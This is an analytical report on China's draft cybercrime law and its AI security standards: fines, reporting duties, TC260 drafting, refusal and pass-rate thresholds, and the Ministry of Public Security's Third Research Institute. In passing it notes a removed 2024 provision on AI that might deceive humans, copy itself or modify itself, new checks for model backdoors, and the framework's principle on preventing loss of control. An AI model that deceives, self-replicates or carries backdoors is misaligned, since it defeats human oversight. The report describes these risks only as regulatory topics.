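| 8 | Security management of AI | The AI rules led by the CAC |
| 40(10) | Duties of generative AI services | The 2023 generative AI measures |
| 41 | Detection of unlabelled AI content | Platforms check metadata under the 2025 labelling rules |
| 42 | Monitoring of users and reports to the police | AI providers report users who break the law |
| 51 | Technical help and decryption | Companies help with investigations; the Counterterrorism Law already requires decryption in terrorism cases |
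| 60 | Fines of up to 5 million yuan | Up to 100,000 yuan under the algorithm rules |

An AI company would notice three changes, the first of which is larger fines. The maximum would be 5 million yuan, 50 times the maximum in the algorithm rules. The anti-fraud law has the same ceiling, so the amount is not extraordinary for Chinese legislation, but it would apply to duties that are now based largely on ministries' rules.

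The second is the flow of information from companies to the police. If a national law required chatbot providers to watch for crime and report it to the police, and fined those that didn't, a cautious provider would probably report more users than it does now. People tell chatbots things they would not post on a forum, and a company that faces a penalty for missing a criminal but none for reporting an innocent person has a reason to report too many users.

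Detection is the third requirement and may be the hardest to comply with. Checking a file for a metadata tag is easy, but recognising AI-made text or video after someone has removed the tag is much harder. Detection software misses some AI-made material and wrongly flags some human-made material. The difficulty of complying would therefore depend largely on how accurate the police expect a company's detection to be.

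The ministry argues for the bill on the grounds of prevention. Article 3 calls for combining prevention with enforcement, putting prevention first and dealing with crime "at the source". This makes some sense for AI, because thousands of people may have read a fake disaster report by the time detectives find its author, and the company that runs the AI tool is far better placed to notice misuse early. The article also promises to protect service providers' lawful interests and to keep online services running normally.

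The draft has drawn criticism abroad, including from Human Rights Watch and the Jamestown Foundation's *China Brief*, and its opening articles give grounds for concern. Article 2 extends liability to Chinese citizens outside China, and to foreign organisations and individuals who serve users inside it, if they breach the law and harm China's national security, its public interest or the rights of its citizens and organisations. "Public interest" can be interpreted broadly, and Article 3 places cybercrime work under the Party's leadership and its "holistic" view of national security, which includes political security. The authorities could use such a law against fraud gangs in Southeast Asia, which are a serious problem, but also against a critic in exile or a foreign AI company whose chatbot gives Chinese users answers the Party dislikes. The promise to protect service providers does not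 protect their users.

The ministry was still pursuing cybercrime legislation in July 2026, according to Jiang. The State Council would have to approve the ministry's draft before sending it to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which normally reads a bill three times before voting and often changes it.

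## The Third Research Institute and AI security standards

China's AI rules require companies to keep unlawful content out of their products but don't specify how much is too much or how to measure it. Technical standards set those limits and measurement methods. The ministry helps write these standards through its Third Research Institute, which also tests security products and sells systems to the police.

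### The institute

The institute is in Shanghai, at 76 Yueyang Road, and belongs directly to the ministry. It opened in 1978 and took its present name in September 1984, according to *公安部第三研究所 the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security* (2022), a profile reproduced on a blog. Its research fields include network security, the Internet of Things, drug control, explosives and image processing. It has one development centre for network security and another for police equipment. AI is not among the listed fields, so its AI work probably grew out of network security.

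### How TC260 makes a standard

TC260 is the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. Its working groups include companies, universities and state institutes, and WG9 is the group for AI. Once the committee approves a project, one organisation leads the drafting with others. The working group votes on whether the text is ready for public comment. After that, the drafters revise it, the committee reviews it again, and two state bodies, SAMR and the Standardization Administration of China, issue it as a national standard.

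WG9 held one of these votes on 18 July 2026 at the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Members voted on whether to seek comments on six guidance documents for AI in broadcasting, education, finance, health care, emergency management and government services, according to 每日新闻摘录's *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (2026), a post on the Sina portal.

The security requirements for generative AI took about two years to go from a first draft to a national standard in effect. The first draft appeared in October 2023. On 29 February 2024, TC260 released *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) as a technical document, which it can publish on its own authority. It released a draft national standard that May. SAMR and the Standardization Administration issued the final version, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November.

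### How a voluntary standard becomes a test

The "T" in the national standard's number, GB/T 45654-2025, marks it as recommended, so a company does not break the law merely by ignoring it. But a company that wants to file a generative AI service has to persuade the CAC that the service is safe, and the standard is the state's most detailed explanation of what "safe" means.

The 2024 document told providers to assess themselves against its requirements when filing and to submit the assessment report. The 2025 standard is less specific, saying that it supports "filing and registration management, testing, and evaluation". It also serves as a reference for regulators and outside evaluators.

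Under the 2024 document, a company marks each provision as "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable" and provides evidence. It may use a different safeguard if it can prove that the effect is the same. If it does not meet a provision, it describes what it has done and how it plans to comply. The company's legal representative, the person responsible for the assessment and the person responsible for the assessment's legal part must sign. A company could therefore file a report that admits failures, but this would give the regulator a reason to refuse approval.

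TC260 is also working on a standard that would bind companies directly, whether or not they had anything to file. At the July meeting, WG9 discussed a mandatory national standard for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks using other software.

### What a company has to measure

Both versions list the same 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern "socialist core values", nine discrimination, five commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers, which matter for sensitive uses such as medicine.

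To prepare its filing, the Hangzhou chatbot company would start with its training data. Before collecting from a website or dataset, it would check a random sample, and if more than 5% of the material was "illegal and unhealthy", it would have to exclude that source. After collecting, it would check again and discard any source over the limit, then filter the remaining data and test the result.

Next the company builds a keyword list, which should have at least 10,000 entries, including 200 or more for each of the eight risks in the first group and 100 or more for each type of discrimination. The minimums for these categories add up to only 2,500, so the company chooses most of the list itself. It also writes at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, 500 questions that the model should refuse, and 500 that it should answer.

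Finally it tests the model. The pass rate applies to what the model itself produces, before any filter has cleaned it up.

| Measure | Threshold | 2024 document | 2025 standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful material in a data source | At most 5% | Required | Required |
| Training data passing a manual check of 4,000 items | At least 96% | Required | For reference |
| Training data passing an automated check of a 10% sample | At least 98% | Required | For reference |
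| Size of keyword list | 10,000, updated weekly | Recommended | For reference |
| Size of main question bank | 2,000, updated monthly | Recommended | For reference |
| Acceptable answers to 1,000 test questions | At least 90% | Required | 90% required; sample size for reference |
| Refusals, when the model should refuse | At least 95% of 300 questions | Required | For reference |
| Refusals, when the model should answer | At most 5% of 300 questions | Required | For reference |

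The numbers barely changed between versions, but many of them now have less formal weight. The 2025 standard keeps the 5% limit and the 90% pass rate in its main text and puts the rest in an appendix of suggested assessment methods. This may make little difference in practice. Under the appendix, the model's output is compliant only if the company meets all the expected results for it, including refusal rates, and an evaluator who needs a method will probably use the appendix's.

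### The political questions

The first group of risks includes incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system, harming national security or the national image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and obscenity, "false and harmful information", and anything else the law prohibits. AI companies in most countries would filter some of this, but "harming the national image" could cover accurate criticism of the government.

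The 90% pass rate is less lenient than it may look, because the questions are designed to provoke bad answers. A model that fails 10% of them would fail far less often in ordinary use. However, the test counts all risks equally. In a question bank of the minimum size, as few as 400 of the 2,000 questions might come from the first group, so a random sample of 1,000 would include about 200 of them. A model could in theory answer half of those badly and still pass if it made no other mistakes.

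The refusal tests are stricter. Of 300 questions that the model should refuse, it may answer no more than 15. It may also refuse no more than 15 of 300 questions that it should answer, which include ones about China's political system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". A company therefore cannot pass by blocking every question that mentions politics, because its model has to discuss these subjects and still give acceptable answers. CSET's introduction to the 2024 translation describes such guidelines as specific to China's tightly censored internet, and risks like algorithmic bias and leaked personal data as ones that other countries also recognise.

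### What changed between the versions

Several demands in the 2024 document are missing from the main text of the 2025 standard:

- **Foundation models.** A provider building on another company's model had to choose one already filed with the authorities.
- **Supply chains.** Companies had to assess whether their supply of chips, software and computing power was secure and stable.
- **Blocked material.** Companies could not train on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules.
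- **Long-term risks.** Providers had to pay attention to AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons.
- **Repeat offenders.** Providers had to act against a user, for example by suspending service, after three prohibited inputs in a row or five in a day. They now set the number themselves.

The new version adds regular checks for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. It also requires models that run on a phone or other device to screen their own output and keep safety logs.

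The removed passage on long-term risks was the closest to what English-speaking researchers call AI safety. TC260 still addresses the subject in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which includes a principle on preventing loss of control and warns that self-improving AI could develop faster than people can foresee or manage. But the framework is general guidance and lacks the numerical thresholds that companies work through for a filing.

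In its introduction to the 2025 translation, CSET questions how far the stricter parts of the standard can be enforced, citing cutthroat competition among Chinese AI companies and how quickly they replace their models.

### The police after the filing

On 6 December 2026, the ministry's Cybersecurity Bureau warned companies not to rely on a filing, which it called an entry procedure and "not proof of safety", according to 第一财经's *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全 需要我们共同维护* (2026). The bureau said that a company that builds an app on someone else's filed model is itself a service provider and must complete its own registration and security assessment.

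The bureau also complained about companies that buy security equipment and never use it, or write policies that nobody follows. If a company cannot prove that it carried out a policy, officers may treat the document as evidence of poor management. This could make the standard useful to the police even though it is voluntary. For example, if a company told the CAC that it updates its keyword list every week, an inspector can easily check whether it does.

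### How much influence the institute has

The institute is listed 29th of 35 drafting organisations in the 2024 document and 31st of 41 in the 2025 standard. The China Electronics Standardization Institute, which belongs to MIIT, is listed first in both, which by convention marks it as the lead drafter. CNCERT, the national computer emergency team under the CAC, is second. Most of the rest are universities and companies, including Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and, in 2025, DeepSeek.

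Neither list shows who wrote which parts. Both also name dozens of individual drafters but omit their employers, so readers cannot tell who represented the institute. An organization near the bottom of a long list may have made a few comments at meetings, or it may have contributed one clause that the police cared about a great deal.

Both versions require extra protection when a company offers AI for important uses such as medicine and finance. The 2025 standard adds "social governance" and "public security" to the list, which would fit a police interest. The institute may have asked for this, but "public security" could just mean public safety here, and any of the other 40 drafters could have proposed the addition.

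The CAC's influence on TC260 is much easier to see. The CAC guided the committee's work on the governance framework, and 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names two CAC bodies as contributors, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre. Other organisations also took part, possibly including the institute, but the announcement does not name them.

The two documents indicate that the institute takes part when companies and agencies settle the technical details, and that it can raise objections and tell the ministry early what is coming. They contain no evidence that it steers the result.

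The institute has also worked on AI assessment outside TC260. In 2024 it worked with the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Ant Group, the company behind the payment app Alipay, to produce a white paper on assessing large models. Ant and institutes of the academy also helped draft both versions of the generative AI requirements, so the same fairly small group seems to work on both the research and the standards.

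The ministry would have more control over standards closer to police work. It issues the GA series of industry standards for police equipment and procedures. MLPS also has its own technical standards, with extra requirements for cloud computing, mobile networks, the Internet of Things and industrial control systems. Adding AI requirements to either set of standards would probably give the ministry more influence than a seat in WG9 does, because the police run MLPS and decide what equipment they buy.

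### Drafter, tester and supplier

In June 2026 the institute certified a product that monitors and protects AI agents, made by the security company 360, also known as Qihoo. It was the first agent security product in China to get this certificate, according to ITBear's *360获国家首张智能体安全“通行证”* (2026). 360 was also among the organizations that drafted the 2025 standard with the institute.

The institute also sells security products. In *上海市公安局青浦分局网络数据安全态势感知平台建设的合同*, a contract that probably dates from 2025, it agreed to supply the police of Shanghai's Qingpu district with a data security monitoring platform for 4.08 million yuan.

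The institute helps write standards, certifies products and competes for police contracts, and it belongs to the ministry whose officers inspect the same industry. It could favour rules that suit its own products or be lenient with a company it works with. A company might also buy a certificate in the hope of a gentler inspection, even if the certificate gives no such protection. The arrangement creates these risks, but neither the certificate nor the contract is evidence of misconduct.

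Some things limit the danger. With 41 drafters, a working-group vote and public comment, it would be hard for one institute to slip in a clause for its own benefit. The Qingpu police awarded their contract by tender. AI companies can also go elsewhere for testing, or, under the 2024 document, do the assessment themselves. Two other state testers moved into AI in September 2026:

- The China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which foreign researchers generally link to the Ministry of State Security, gave its first AI security qualifications to six companies. 360 was among them, according to company publicity in 财经网's *360首批获得国家级人工智能安全一级资质* (2026).
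- A Shanghai city testing centre opened a public platform that checks models for unlawful output, bias and factual errors, and verifies AI labels. It did so under the guidance of the city's cyberspace office, according to 上海经信委's *上海市信息安全测评认证中心发布全国首个生成式人工智能安全测试公共服务平台* (2026).

China's certification regulations forbid certifiers from having ties of interest with government agencies, and from developing and marketing products in ways that could compromise their impartiality. An institute inside a ministry seems to break the first rule. SAMR supervises certification, so it would have to raise the question with the police.
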